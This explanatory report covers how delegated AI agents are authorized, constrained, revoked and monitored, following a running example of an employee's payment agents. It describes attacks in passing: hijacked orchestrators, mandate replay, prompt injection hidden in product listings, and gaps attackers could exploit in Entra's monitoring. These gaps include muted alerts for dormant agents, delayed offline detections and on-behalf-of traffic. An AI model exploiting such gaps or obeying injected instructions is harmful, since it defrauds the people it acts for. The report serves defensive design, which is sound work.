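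The records can still help show where a task went wrong. Dalugoda compares the problem to an intern who goes out for a coffee and returns with a pound of beans. Suppose Dana asked for one invoice to be paid, the orchestrator summarized the task as "settle the balance with supplier-118", and the sub-agent summarized it as "pay $6,000 outstanding". An investigator could see that the orchestrator had changed the task from paying one invoice to settling the balance. This only works if the summaries are accurate, and a hijacked agent can write a misleading one with a valid signature. The revision lets a component outside the agent's control record the hops, which should help.

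### Why each link may only narrow the authority

HDP would record an attempt to pay $6,000, but something else has to stop it. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a token that could. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit, an existing format in which the holder of a token can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The person or system that starts the chain signs the first block, which sets the permitted actions, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the recipient, states the purpose and may reduce the authority. Dana's chain might look like this:

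```
block 0   Dana -> orchestrator        pay, up to $5,000
block 1   orchestrator -> sub-agent   pay, up to $4,800, for invoice 118
```

The sub-agent's ceiling is the smallest in the chain, which is the orchestrator's $4,800 rather than Dana's $5,000. If the sub-agent orders a payment of $6,000, the bank refuses because the amount exceeds that ceiling. If the sub-agent adds a third block giving a helper a $6,000 ceiling, the whole token fails verification. The bank would also refuse a payment of $4,900, which is within Dana's ceiling but above the orchestrator's.

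In general, if *scope*ₖ is the set of actions open to the agent at link *k*, every link must satisfy

*scope*ₖ ⊆ *scope*ₖ₋₁

Without this rule, an attacker who hijacked the orchestrator could bypass Dana's limit by having it grant a sub-agent $50,000, and the bank would find a valid signature at every step. Under the rule, a hijacked agent can misuse only the authority it already had. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's token exchange does not enforce the rule by itself.

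The rule does not prevent an agent from combining permissions in harmful ways. Permission to update a supplier's bank details and permission to pay suppliers may each be reasonable, but an agent with both can redirect a payment to a fraudster. *Bounded Agents* therefore also calls for limits on combinations of actions.

Narrowing also doesn't limit total spending. The orchestrator could give two sub-agents $4,800 each, and although every link would be narrower than the one above it, the sub-agents could together spend $9,600. A single sub-agent could also pay $4,800 twice. Zhu and Wang (2026) observe in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that AIP's ceiling applies to each token and that tracking the running total is left to other software. If Dana meant $5,000 as the limit for the whole week, the chain doesn't enforce that limit.

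Zhu and Wang treat a budget like cash. When the orchestrator gives a sub-agent $3,000, it has only $2,000 left to give. This can still fail if the sub-agent sends a payment order and the bank's reply gets lost. The orchestrator assumes the sub-agent has crashed, takes back the $3,000 and gives it to another sub-agent, which spends it. Then the first payment goes through. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang would keep the money reserved until the payment gateway confirms whether the payment happened. If nobody can ever establish that, the money stays out of the budget permanently, which is inconvenient for Dana but safer than paying twice.

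### Revoking a link in the middle

Suppose the employer discovers at 10:41 that someone has hijacked the orchestrator, and revokes the orchestrator's authority. At 10:42 the sub-agent presents its $4,800 token to the bank. Dana's grant and the sub-agent's key are both still valid, but the bank should refuse the token because the sub-agent's authority came through the orchestrator.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes a check that would catch this. The verifier works back from the last link to the root, checking each link's signature, narrowing of authority and revocation status. One revoked link invalidates the chain, and the verifier must not reuse the result of an earlier check.

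It is hard to tell the bank within a minute that the employer has revoked the orchestrator. South compares two designs. With token exchange, each agent asks an authorization server for a narrower token. The server can refuse new requests as soon as the employer revokes the orchestrator, but every handover has to wait for the server. With Biscuit or Macaroons, a similar format, agents narrow their tokens offline, which is faster and works across organisations. But the issuer may not know which further tokens exist, and South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved.

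The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a protocol that services can use to notify one another of security events in nearly real time. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. If the sub-agent's token allows one payment, it can make at most one bad payment, however late the bank learns of a problem. But the bank has to keep count, and services that accept the same token have to share that count. This brings back some of the coordination that offline tokens avoid.

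It is also unclear how far a revocation should spread. In *xChk* (2026), deleting a parent agent revokes all its descendants and their API keys. That is safe when each agent has only one parent, but a fraud-checking agent might serve both Dana's orchestrator and a colleague's, and revoking it would cut off both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes VERA, a system that removes only the revoked link, so a shared agent keeps working as long as it has another valid path. The bank would then have to know which path each request relies on, or the fraud checker could continue the hijacked orchestrator's work under the colleague's authority.

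A company may want to restrict an agent before it is sure enough to revoke the agent's authority. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. With this separation, the bank could keep the sub-agent's $4,800 grant in place but limit the sub-agent to reading account data while someone investigates the orchestrator, although no design of this kind can recall a payment that has already left the bank.

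### Proving that a request fits a policy without revealing private details

These records can reveal details that Dana's employer may not want every bank and supplier to know, such as each clerk's role and spending limit. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes using such proofs to show that a request satisfies a policy.

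In their prototype the agent publishes an identifier, a hash of its planned action, a number for one-time use and a time. It keeps its secret key, the plan and its private attributes to itself. The proof establishes that the agent knows private values for which all of these conditions hold:

Hash(secret key, random value) = public identifier

Hash(plan) = published hash

Policy(private attributes, plan) = true

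For Dana's payment, the policy might require that the amount not exceed the clerk's limit. The bank would learn that $4,800 is within the limit but not whether the limit is $5,000 or $50,000. The bank would also have to hash the order it received and compare the result with the published hash, because otherwise the agent could prove that one payment complies with the policy and then order a different one.

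Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández ran the prototype 20 times on a desktop computer. On average, generating a proof took about 352 milliseconds and verifying it took about 309. The proof was 805 bytes. These times include starting the program for every run, so they show that the method is practical for an occasional payment but are a poor guide to the speed of a permanently running service. The policy was also small, at 531 arithmetic constraints, and larger policies take longer to generate proofs for.

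Unlike the full model, the prototype does not bind the proof to the circumstances of the request or to an explicit policy version. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also did not test a chain of agents, in which each proof would have to establish that the agent's scope falls within the previous agent's. Their type of proof needs a trusted setup, a one-time procedure that produces the keys for making and checking proofs, and everyone has to trust that whoever ran it did so honestly.

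A more basic weakness is that none of the published conditions ties the private attributes to anything the employer has signed. An agent that supplies its own inputs could enter a limit of $1 million and produce a valid proof that $6,000 is within it. To prevent this, the employer could sign Dana's limit, and the proof could check that signature without revealing the limit, but this would make the proof larger.

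### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the bank has a chain of valid signatures from Dana to the sub-agent, each link narrows the scope of the one before, and nobody has revoked anything. The bank then knows that someone used Dana's key to grant a certain scope and that the payment falls within it.

Dana's signature doesn't show whether Dana understood the grant. People sign things they haven't read, so a signature can't ensure that the user knowingly granted the listed privileges, as South and colleagues hope it will. South gives the example of an agent that manages an advertising budget and makes hundreds of changes in seconds. If it asked for approval each time, the analyst in charge would soon approve everything by reflex. South would have people approve a policy in advance instead. One large decision would then replace hundreds of small ones, so if Dana misread max_per_payment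 that week, the mistake would affect every payment.

The bank also can't tell whether Dana was the one using the key. An agent that can reach Dana's key on a laptop may be able to sign its own delegation. If the employer's server holds the key, as an HDP issuer's server might, anyone who controls the server can create a grant in Dana's name. Narrowing doesn't protect against this, because the thief writes the first block, which sets the maximum authority. Hardware that requires a touch or a fingerprint for each signature would make theft harder, though Dana could still approve the wrong request.

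Finally, the agent may have misunderstood the task. A payment of $4,800 to an approved supplier is within the scope even if the employer paid the same invoice last week. More detailed rules would catch some of these errors. A rule that permits one payment for invoice 118 would stop the duplicate if the bank or the employer tracked payments against that invoice. But Dana would have to know about the invoice in advance, and an agent that needs a separate rule for every invoice saves her little work.

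A delegation record could still matter in a dispute. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable for acts that a third party reasonably believed the principal had authorized. South and colleagues argue that third parties would rely less on appearances if they could check a signed grant. They also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, if two companies agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. A supplier that agreed to check delegation records but didn't might be unable to hold Dana's employer to a mistaken order. How courts will apply agency law to AI agents remains uncertain.

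### New formats or existing standards

Prakash argues that agents need a new protocol because no existing one does everything they need. With OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token's permissions, so an agent cannot create a restricted token for a helper while offline. Macaroons allow this, but verification uses a shared secret, so anyone who can verify a macaroon can also forge one. Biscuit solves both problems but has no standard way to look up who an agent is or to carry its tokens over the protocols that agents use.

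AIP adds little overhead. In Prakash's tests, each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and AIP accounted for less than 0.1% of the total delay in a working system of several agents. It also rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried, which covered forgeries and violations of the protocol's rules. A bad payment within the limits would not break any of those rules.

Some of Prakash's arguments against the alternatives are weaker. Prakash writes that OAuth's token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, but this overlooks the nested `act` entries that *Bounded Agents* mentions. Prakash also dismisses AIMS partly because its authorization section was still a placeholder, which was no longer true by July.

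The main argument for using existing standards is that it avoids fragmentation. South warns that if every vendor invents its own agent identity, developers will have to build the same integration repeatedly, and each system will have its own vulnerabilities. There are already signs of fragmentation. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes another protocol and discusses five close competitors, including AIP and HDP. Another advantage of existing standards, which Lombardo pointed to, is that much of the stack already runs in production.

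The two approaches can work together. Prakash accepts that OAuth could authenticate the connection while AIP carries the chain. Dalugoda's October revision lets the HDP record travel inside other systems' credentials. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, keeps existing identity credentials and adds a separate signed grant for the authority, so that an employer can withdraw an agent's permission without cancelling its identity. (The blockchain in the title is optional.)

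Dana's payment doesn't seem to need a new format. Both agents belong to the employer, whose authorization server can issue a narrower token at each handover and stop issuing them if something goes wrong. Narrowing tokens offline is more useful when agents from several organisations hand work to one another and no single server has authority over all of them, but revocation is also hardest in that case.

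Neither approach determines what the grant should contain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that a few early proposals agree on the basics: preserving the chain, narrowing the scope at every hop, tying authority to a task and producing evidence for an audit. They leave open how to describe a task precisely enough for software to enforce and simply enough for a person to understand. Purchases are among the easier cases because a payee, an amount and a list of goods describe most of what the buyer cares about.

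## How Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties authority to one purchase

When someone buys shoes online, the shop and the card issuer infer consent from the buyer looking at the cart, entering the card details and clicking "buy". The issuer may also ask for a code or a fingerprint. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* points out that payment systems rely on this direct involvement for authentication, authorization and liability. If an agent clicks the button, the click no longer shows that a person saw the price. The shop cannot tell whether the buyer wanted these shoes or the agent misread the request, and it may be unclear who has to pay for a mistake.

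Google published the first version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases an agent makes while the buyer is away. Google has also contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes sign-in standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group.

Version 0.2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on ordinary software at the shop and the payment companies to compare each purchase with a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay.

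### Two mandates and one hash

Each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, typically a digital wallet that holds the buyer's card. The merchant's payment processor also checks the payment mandate, and the card network may receive a copy.

Both mandates refer to a checkout that the merchant has signed, with the items, the price and terms such as the returns policy. Let

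*h* = Hash(signed checkout)

The checkout mandate contains the checkout's hash, *h*, as `checkout_hash`, and the payment mandate contains the same value as `transaction_id`. If the merchant raises the price from $199 to $219, the new checkout has a different hash and neither mandate matches it. For the same reason, a thief can't use a stolen payment mandate for another cart. The wallet receives *h* but not the cart, so it can approve a $199 payment to a shoe shop without receiving details of the shoes. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant's signature to include some randomness, because otherwise an outsider might identify the cart by comparing *h* with the hashes of likely carts.

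A closed mandate authorizes one finished checkout. An open mandate sets limits for a checkout that does not exist yet.

The agent drafts the mandates, but the buyer approves them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. It might be a wallet app, a browser or a fixed part of the agent's own app. In one trust model, the trusted surface then signs with a key that belongs to the buyer's digital credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the buyer approves. A merchant that accepts the company's signature has to rely on its claim that the buyer agreed, much as an investigator has to trust the issuer in Dalugoda's first version of HDP.

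### Dana approves the final cart

The documentation's sample order is a $199 pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9. Suppose Dana wants to buy them and is holding the phone.

1. The agent finds the sneakers and assembles a cart. The merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent selects Dana's card from the wallet and drafts the two closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows Dana the shoes, the price and the card. Dana approves with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
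4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the current cart and asks its payment processor to take the money.
6. The processor checks that the token is for this checkout. It signs a payment receipt, and the merchant signs a checkout receipt.

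Dana has approved a particular amount, payee and pair of shoes. European payment rules already require approval of the amount and payee for many online payments. AP2's documentation says an ordinary web checkout could often do the same job here, since Dana is present.

### Dana sets limits and leaves

Dana might instead write "buy me gold sneakers in size 9 if they drop below $200". AP2 can enforce the price limit, but it has no standard rule for a description. Its rule for goods, set out in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, is a list of acceptable product identifiers and a quantity. The agent therefore has to turn "gold sneakers" into specific products before Dana leaves, and Dana has to approve the result. Much simplified, the two open mandates look like this:

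```
open checkout mandate
  acceptable_items:   supershoe_gold_womens_9
  quantity:           1
  allowed_merchants:  Demo Merchant
  agent_key:          (the agent's public key)
  expires:            in one hour

open payment mandate
  max:                $200
  allowed_payees:     Demo Merchant
  reference:          Hash(open checkout mandate)
  agent_key:          (the agent's public key)
  expires:            in one hour
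```

The one-hour limit comes from the documentation's sample. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, which could be weeks if the agent is waiting for a sale.

When the price falls to $199, the merchant signs a checkout and the agent writes the two closed mandates. This time the agent signs them with its own key:

*closed mandate* = Sign(agent's key, purchase details, *h*, Hash(*open mandate*))

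The agent sends each closed mandate with the open mandate that authorizes it. The merchant or wallet checks the signature on the open mandate, uses the agent's key inside it to check the closed mandate, and compares the purchase with the limits. The purchase fails if the price is $205, the size is wrong, or the agent has added a second pair or a pair of socks to the cart.

A merchant that is unsure what Dana wants can return an error called `unresolved_constraint`. The agent then has to bring Dana back to approve the final cart. This is safe, but Dana may not see the message until the sale has ended.

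The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, so the sample's `max: 20000` means $200, but another example sets a maximum of `100.50`. A wallet that followed the second example and treated amounts as dollars would read Dana's limit as $20,000.

### What the shop, the issuer and a dispute handler can verify

| | Dana approves the cart | Dana sets limits in advance |
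|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The mandate matches the checkout that the merchant signed | Dana's mandate names the agent's key, this merchant and these products |
| Wallet, and the network or issuer if it receives the mandate | The approved amount, payee and card | The amount is within the limit, the payee is on the list and the agent's key is the right one |
| Dispute handler | Which cart and payment the mandates covered, and whether the merchant and processor accepted them | The limits, what the agent chose and whether it stayed within them |
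| Nobody | Whether Dana read the screen | Whether the listed products are what Dana meant |

The card issuer may know less than the table suggests. Under AP2, the payment mandate "may be shared" with the issuer, but the issuer might instead receive an ordinary card transaction with a signal that an agent took part. An issuer that doubts the payment can still challenge it, and Dana would have to respond on a trusted screen.

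When Dana is away, only the merchant compares the cart with the product list, because the wallet never sees the cart. The merchant has an interest in completing the sale. If it skipped this check, the wallet could still approve the payment, and the error might not be discovered until Dana complained.

Each of the two receipts contains the hash of the closed mandate it responds to, the time, and whether the merchant or processor accepted that mandate. The checkout receipt also includes an order number and the payment receipt a payment number, but neither shows that the right shoes arrived.

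In a dispute, the handler recomputes *h* from the stored checkout and confirms that both mandates and both receipts belong together. This requires the original files, since even reformatting one would change its hash. A wallet or card network holds only the payment half, so it has to get the checkout mandate from the merchant or the agent. AP2 doesn't specify how long they must keep it, how others can request it or how much weight it should carry. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, writes that disputes still depend on what the user authorized, what the agent could do and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds. The handler can answer these questions from the mandates if someone has kept them.

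AP2 also doesn't specify which agents a merchant should admit to its site. Its *Implementation Considerations* leaves that to the surrounding commerce system. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, covers this earlier step. An agent that Visa has approved signs its web requests using HTTP Message Signatures, the general method that WIMSE also adapts, and the merchant checks the signature against the agent's published key. This helps the merchant distinguish an approved shopping agent from a scraper before any cart exists, and shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The signature covers the web address but not the contents of a cart, so it can't replace a mandate, though a merchant could use both. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single protocol to win, because there probably won't be one.

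### Using a mandate twice or in the wrong place

Suppose Dana's agent sends a payment mandate, gets no reply for two seconds and sends it again. Both copies have a valid signature and neither has expired. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) examined this kind of failure in AP2 before version 0.2. They note that agents routinely retry requests and run tasks in parallel. An attacker could also copy a mandate from a debugging log and replay it. In a context-binding failure, someone uses a mandate meant for one shop or task for a different one, perhaps through a payment processor that serves both.

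Lan and colleagues found that AP2 did not require verifiers to use each mandate only once or to check its context at the moment of payment. They propose a verifier that sits between the agents and the merchants and makes two extra checks. For the first, the mandate contains a signed hash of its intended context:

*context* = Hash(task, agent, merchant, scope)

The verifier recomputes this value from the incoming request and rejects any mismatch. Each mandate also contains a one-time number, which the verifier looks up and records in a single step so that two copies submitted at the same time cannot both pass.

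They tested the design in a simulation with a mock merchant. A baseline verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the replays or redirected mandates. The full verifier stopped all of them, and in a test of 5,000 requests it rejected no legitimate ones. The one-time number alone caught only repeats in the same context, and the context hash alone caught only redirected mandates. At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds, most of it spent checking signatures, and the list of used numbers peaked at about 12 megabytes.

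The perfect score is not very informative, because a verifier that stores used numbers will always catch repeats. The overhead figures are more useful, since they suggest that the checks would be practical for payment companies. But the list of used numbers stays small partly because the verifier deletes each one after a short window, 60 seconds in the standard setting, and rejects any mandate older than that. An open mandate may last for weeks, and a wallet would have to keep a record of its use for the whole period.

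Version 0.2 closes part of the gap. A closed mandate is valid only for one signed checkout, and an open one works only with the named agent's key. To prevent double spending, the agent must not sign overlapping closed mandates from one open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier one. Wallets, networks and processors *may* refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to. This leaves the main duty with the agent, the party that AP2 trusts least. (The text even assigns it to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which would be the language model. This is presumably a slip, as elsewhere the documentation suggests having deterministic code check each mandate before the agent's key signs it.)

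### Attacks that happen before anyone signs

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't help if someone manipulates an agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested prompt injection against an AP2-style shopping agent whose user was present. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks manipulated product rankings and leaked user data even though the mandates were properly signed. In Dana's case, a hidden instruction in a product listing could push a $150 pair of sneakers down the agent's list. The trusted surface would correctly show the $199 pair, and Dana would approve it without knowing about the cheaper one.

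AP2 relies on limits to cap the damage if the model makes a poor choice. This works reasonably well for money, since with a $200 limit the manipulation costs Dana at most $200. But a limit can't help the agent judge which pair is the better buy.

Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 of the protocol and listed 48 threats, eight of which they rated high in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to attack, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight there. Some threats depend on how companies connect their systems. If the shopping agent and the merchant's agent get their data from the same tool server, for example, whoever controls that server can influence both sides of the sale. On a marketplace, the shoes may also come from a business other than the merchant named in Dana's mandate.

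Their scores are higher for poisoning the agent's information before signing (7.2 out of 10) than for replaying a mandate (6.3, or 6.7 where several agents work in parallel). The order depends on the scoring method, which averages a conventional severity score with one for how much the attack exploits agent features, then reduces the result slightly. On the conventional score alone, replay ranks higher, at 8.9 against 8.3. A wallet provider would be wrong to postpone replay protection because of the combined ranking.

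Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, used Tamarin, a program that proves a property of a protocol model or finds a sequence of steps that violates it. Of the 86 cases they examined across AP2 and three other payment protocols, 46 were known problems or calibration cases and 40 were new. In many, each step is valid but the combined result is inconsistent, such as a payment that doesn't match its authorization. For each violation they kept, they added the missing check to the model and proved that it worked there, but this doesn't show that the check works in a deployed wallet.

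*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) lists 14 flaws in AP2 version 0.2.0, most of them in Google's sample Python code. In a live test of one flaw, a merchant server answered an unauthenticated client. Production systems may not share the flaws in the sample code, although developers do copy such code. The paper attributes three of the flaws to the specification, including a failure to enforce limits on payees. The claim about payees looks doubtful, since version 0.2 requires a check whenever a mandate limits them.

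### Whether the principal had authority to give

Dana can sign for sneakers because the money is Dana's. If Dana signs for office supplies with an employer's money, the mandate proves that Dana approved the purchase but not that the employer allows Dana to make it. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), who are executives of ChainIT, describe their company's protocol, which is intended to supply that evidence.

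The employer keeps a versioned record of who may spend, for what purpose, up to what limits and with whose approval. Dana can grant an agent part of that authority. Before each payment, the system checks the grant against the current record and approves a hash of the exact transaction. If the employer withdrew Dana's purchasing authority on Tuesday, an agent with a grant from Monday could no longer pay, even though Dana's signature would still verify. If the payee is new or the account has changed, the system sends the payment to a person with independent authority, who has to approve that exact transaction with a biometric check.

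AP2 also has a budget rule that adds up everything an agent spends under one open mandate. But suppose the employer allows Dana $10,000 a week, and Dana signs two mandates with budgets of $8,000 each. Two agents could then spend $16,000 without breaking either budget. ChainIT's design, like Zhu and Wang's, reserves money before each payment, but it counts that money against the employer's limit, so the two agents together could not spend more than $10,000.

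After the reservation, the system issues a single-use credential for that transaction, and the payment service uses it up when it sends the money. This protects the employer only if every payment passes through such a checkpoint. An agent with a company card number could spend outside the system, and the weekly total would not include that spending. The employer's record also has to be correct. If nobody updates it when Dana changes jobs, the protocol will verify authority that Dana should no longer have.

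## How Microsoft Entra blocks agents that depart from their usual behaviour

Mandates, delegation chains and spending records enforce limits set in advance. Someone who steals an agent's key or misleads the agent can do a lot of damage within those limits. Card issuers, who have long faced the same problem, compare each purchase with the customer's past purchases and question unusual ones. Microsoft does something similar for agents in Entra, the identity service many companies use to sign their staff in to software.

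Three parts of Entra work together. Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity. ID Protection compares the agent's activity with a baseline of its usual behaviour and assigns it a risk level. Conditional Access applies the company's rules when the agent requests an access token, and can refuse the token if the agent is risky. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* warns that without a rule blocking risky agents, a compromised agent can keep its access indefinitely, even after ID Protection has flagged it.

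### From a baseline to a refused token

Suppose Dana's employer uses Entra, and invoice-agent-7 also has a night job that involves no user. It matches invoices with deliveries, signing in about 20 times and opening the invoice mailbox and the supplier database. One night a thief who has its credentials goes looking for the payroll system. Microsoft lists six detections that could raise the agent's risk level:

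| Detection | What triggers it | How it might arise here |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets something it doesn't usually access | It asks for a token for payroll |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | It signs in 600 times instead of 20 |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach something it has no permission for, and fails | Payroll turns it away |
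| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra already considers risky | A thief with Dana's password starts the agent |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised | The security team finds the theft |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft | The thief uses a familiar toolkit |

Only the first two clearly depend on the agent's own history. A failed access attempt is suspicious in any agent, although an agent can also make one by mistake when no one has stolen its credentials.

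Each detection contributes to a risk level of low, medium or high. Microsoft specifies the resulting level in only one case: an administrator's confirmation sets it to high.

1. ID Protection raises invoice-agent-7 to high risk.
2. The agent's token expires, or the agent needs a token for another service, and it asks Entra for a new one.
3. Conditional Access looks up the rules for this agent and this service.
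4. A rule blocks high-risk agents, so Entra issues no token.

Microsoft supplies a ready-made policy that blocks high-risk agents, and a company can add one that also blocks medium-risk agents. Microsoft recommends starting a new policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking it. Entra can ask a person with an unusual sign-in for a second proof of identity, but an agent running unattended has nobody to provide one, so the choice is largely between blocking the agent and allowing it.

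An administrator who investigates the alert can select "confirm compromise", which triggers the block, or "disable", which stops all of the agent's sign-ins. The other options, "confirm safe" and "dismiss risk", both clear the alert, but Entra tries to avoid flagging similar activity after "confirm safe" and continues to flag it after "dismiss risk". An administrator who wrongly confirms the payroll visit as safe may therefore make the thief's next visit harder to notice.

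Someone also has to receive the alert. In Microsoft's scheme, an agent's owner handles technical problems and incidents, while its sponsor is accountable for its business purpose. Microsoft warns that disabling an agent leaves its permissions in the directory, so re-enabling it restores them all without a new approval.

### How long Entra takes to learn an agent's habits

A new agent has no usual behaviour to compare its actions against. The change log *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 Microsoft dropped the "preview" label from ID Protection for agents and described a feature called Learning Mode. This feature mutes behavioural alerts for agents that have too little history because they are new or have been inactive for a period. A separate detection runs alongside it to catch plainly malicious behaviour while an agent is new.

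Microsoft does not say how long Learning Mode lasts. For human users, the detection that flags sign-ins from places too far apart for normal travel learns a new user's habits for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. That rule would suit agents poorly, because an agent such as invoice-agent-7 would reach ten logins halfway through its first night, before Entra had recorded how it behaves at a weekend, at month-end or when a supplier sends an unusual invoice.

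Muting alerts after inactivity is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, but it also gives attackers a reason to prefer dormant agents. An agent that prepares a quarterly tax return might come back every three months with its behavioural alerts muted. Microsoft has a partial remedy in preview. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to the product's documentation, describes an optional policy that notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity and disables the agent after 90. Under that policy, someone would have to re-enable the quarterly agent four times a year.

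### Alerts after the event

In its documentation from the preview period, Microsoft marked all six detections as "offline", meaning Entra calculates them after the sign-in. The thief could get a token for payroll at 10:42, copy the salaries at 10:43 and trigger an alert some time later. Microsoft later edited its Conditional Access overview to list real-time risk information among the signals Conditional Access uses, but the overview covers people as well as agents, so it is weak evidence that any agent detection now runs during a sign-in.

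Faster detection would still leave a delay before Entra blocks the agent. Microsoft explains that Conditional Access runs when Entra issues or refreshes a token. If an agent's risk rises at 10:45 and its token expires at 11:00, the token can work for another 15 minutes. Some services support Continuous Access Evaluation, which lets Entra cut off access within moments of certain events, but others only check the token's signature and expiry time.

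Conditional Access also covers only services that rely on Entra for sign-in. An agent that reaches a database with an API key does not request a token from Entra, so Entra cannot block that access.

### Agents that borrow a user's permissions

When Dana signs in to an agent and asks it to read some email, the agent exchanges Dana's sign-in for a token that carries Dana's delegated permissions. Microsoft calls this the on-behalf-of flow and describes it as the most common way for agents to get access. The token's subject is Dana, so Conditional Access applies the rules for Dana, and a rule that blocks high-risk agents doesn't apply. Microsoft now states in its documentation that selecting an agent identity in a policy does not cover on-behalf-of traffic, as *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records.

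The risk detections follow the same division. Under the June revision, Entra attributes risky activity in the on-behalf-of flow to the user, and its agent detections cover agents that act autonomously. Microsoft says this lets a company deal with a compromised user session without interrupting the agent's work for everyone else. The revised rule does not fit well with the detection for sign-ins by risky users, which the earlier documentation counted against the agent.

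That makes sense if somebody has stolen Dana's session. It works less well if someone has used a doctored invoice to hijack the agent. Dana may then lose access to email while the agent keeps working for a colleague with the same invoice in its files. An investigator would also find the alert under Dana's name, much the same problem that impersonation causes in a log.

A third arrangement gives an agent its own user account, with a mailbox and access to the company's chat, so that it can work like a member of staff. These accounts need a separate policy because neither a rule for "all agent identities" nor one for "all users" includes them. To cover all three arrangements, a company therefore has to write rules for people, agents and agents' user accounts, and then check that every agent falls under the rule its administrators intended.

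### Passing the warning to other services

The employer may know at 10:45 that invoice-agent-7 is risky while the bank is still accepting its tokens. The Shared Signals Framework, which South suggested for spreading news of a revocation, can carry this warning too. The bank subscribes to a stream of events from the employer's identity system. When the agent's risk changes, the employer sends a signed message, which in simplified form looks like this:

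```
issuer:          id.employer.example
subject:         invoice-agent-7
event:           risk-level-change
previous_level:  low
current_level:   high
time:            10:45
```

The bank checks the signature and finds the tokens it has accepted from this agent. It should stop accepting them, even though their signatures are valid and they have not expired. It should also discard any saved decision to let the agent through, and send the agent back to the authorization server for a new token. The server applies the current policy and refuses a token to a high-risk agent. The agent's own software, and any gateway that stores tokens for it, should also discard their copies. If the alarm is false, the agent can ask for new tokens.

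Kasselman and colleagues include Shared Signals among the standards that AIMS builds on, and their monitoring layer changes an agent's access based on its observed behaviour. Shared Signals only delivers the message, though. The employer and the bank must use the same identifier for the agent, or the bank won't know which tokens to drop. If the message is about Dana instead, the bank has to decide whether to cut off only Dana's agents or Dana as well. Short token lifetimes are still a useful backstop for services that never subscribed or missed the message.

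Entra provides its agent risk data through a programming interface and can export it to log storage or security monitoring tools. A company could use either method to warn its partners. Those warnings would include false alarms, so a mistaken alert at the company could lead a partner bank to block legitimate payments.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A detector catches 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. On an average day it produces

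true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,050 is real, although the detector sounds excellent. In general, if π is the share of actions that are harmful, the share of alerts that are real, called precision, is

precision = (π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

When π is tiny, the result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add half a true alert a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alerts a day.

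| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms a day | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.09% | 8.7% |
| Review time at five minutes each | About 834 hours | About 9 hours |

At a false positive rate of 1%, automatic blocking would stop 10,000 legitimate actions a day. Having people review the alerts instead would take more than 100 full-time reviewers, nearly all of whom would see no attack on a given day. Alerts from such a detector are still worth logging or combining with other evidence, but an alert alone can't justify blocking an action.

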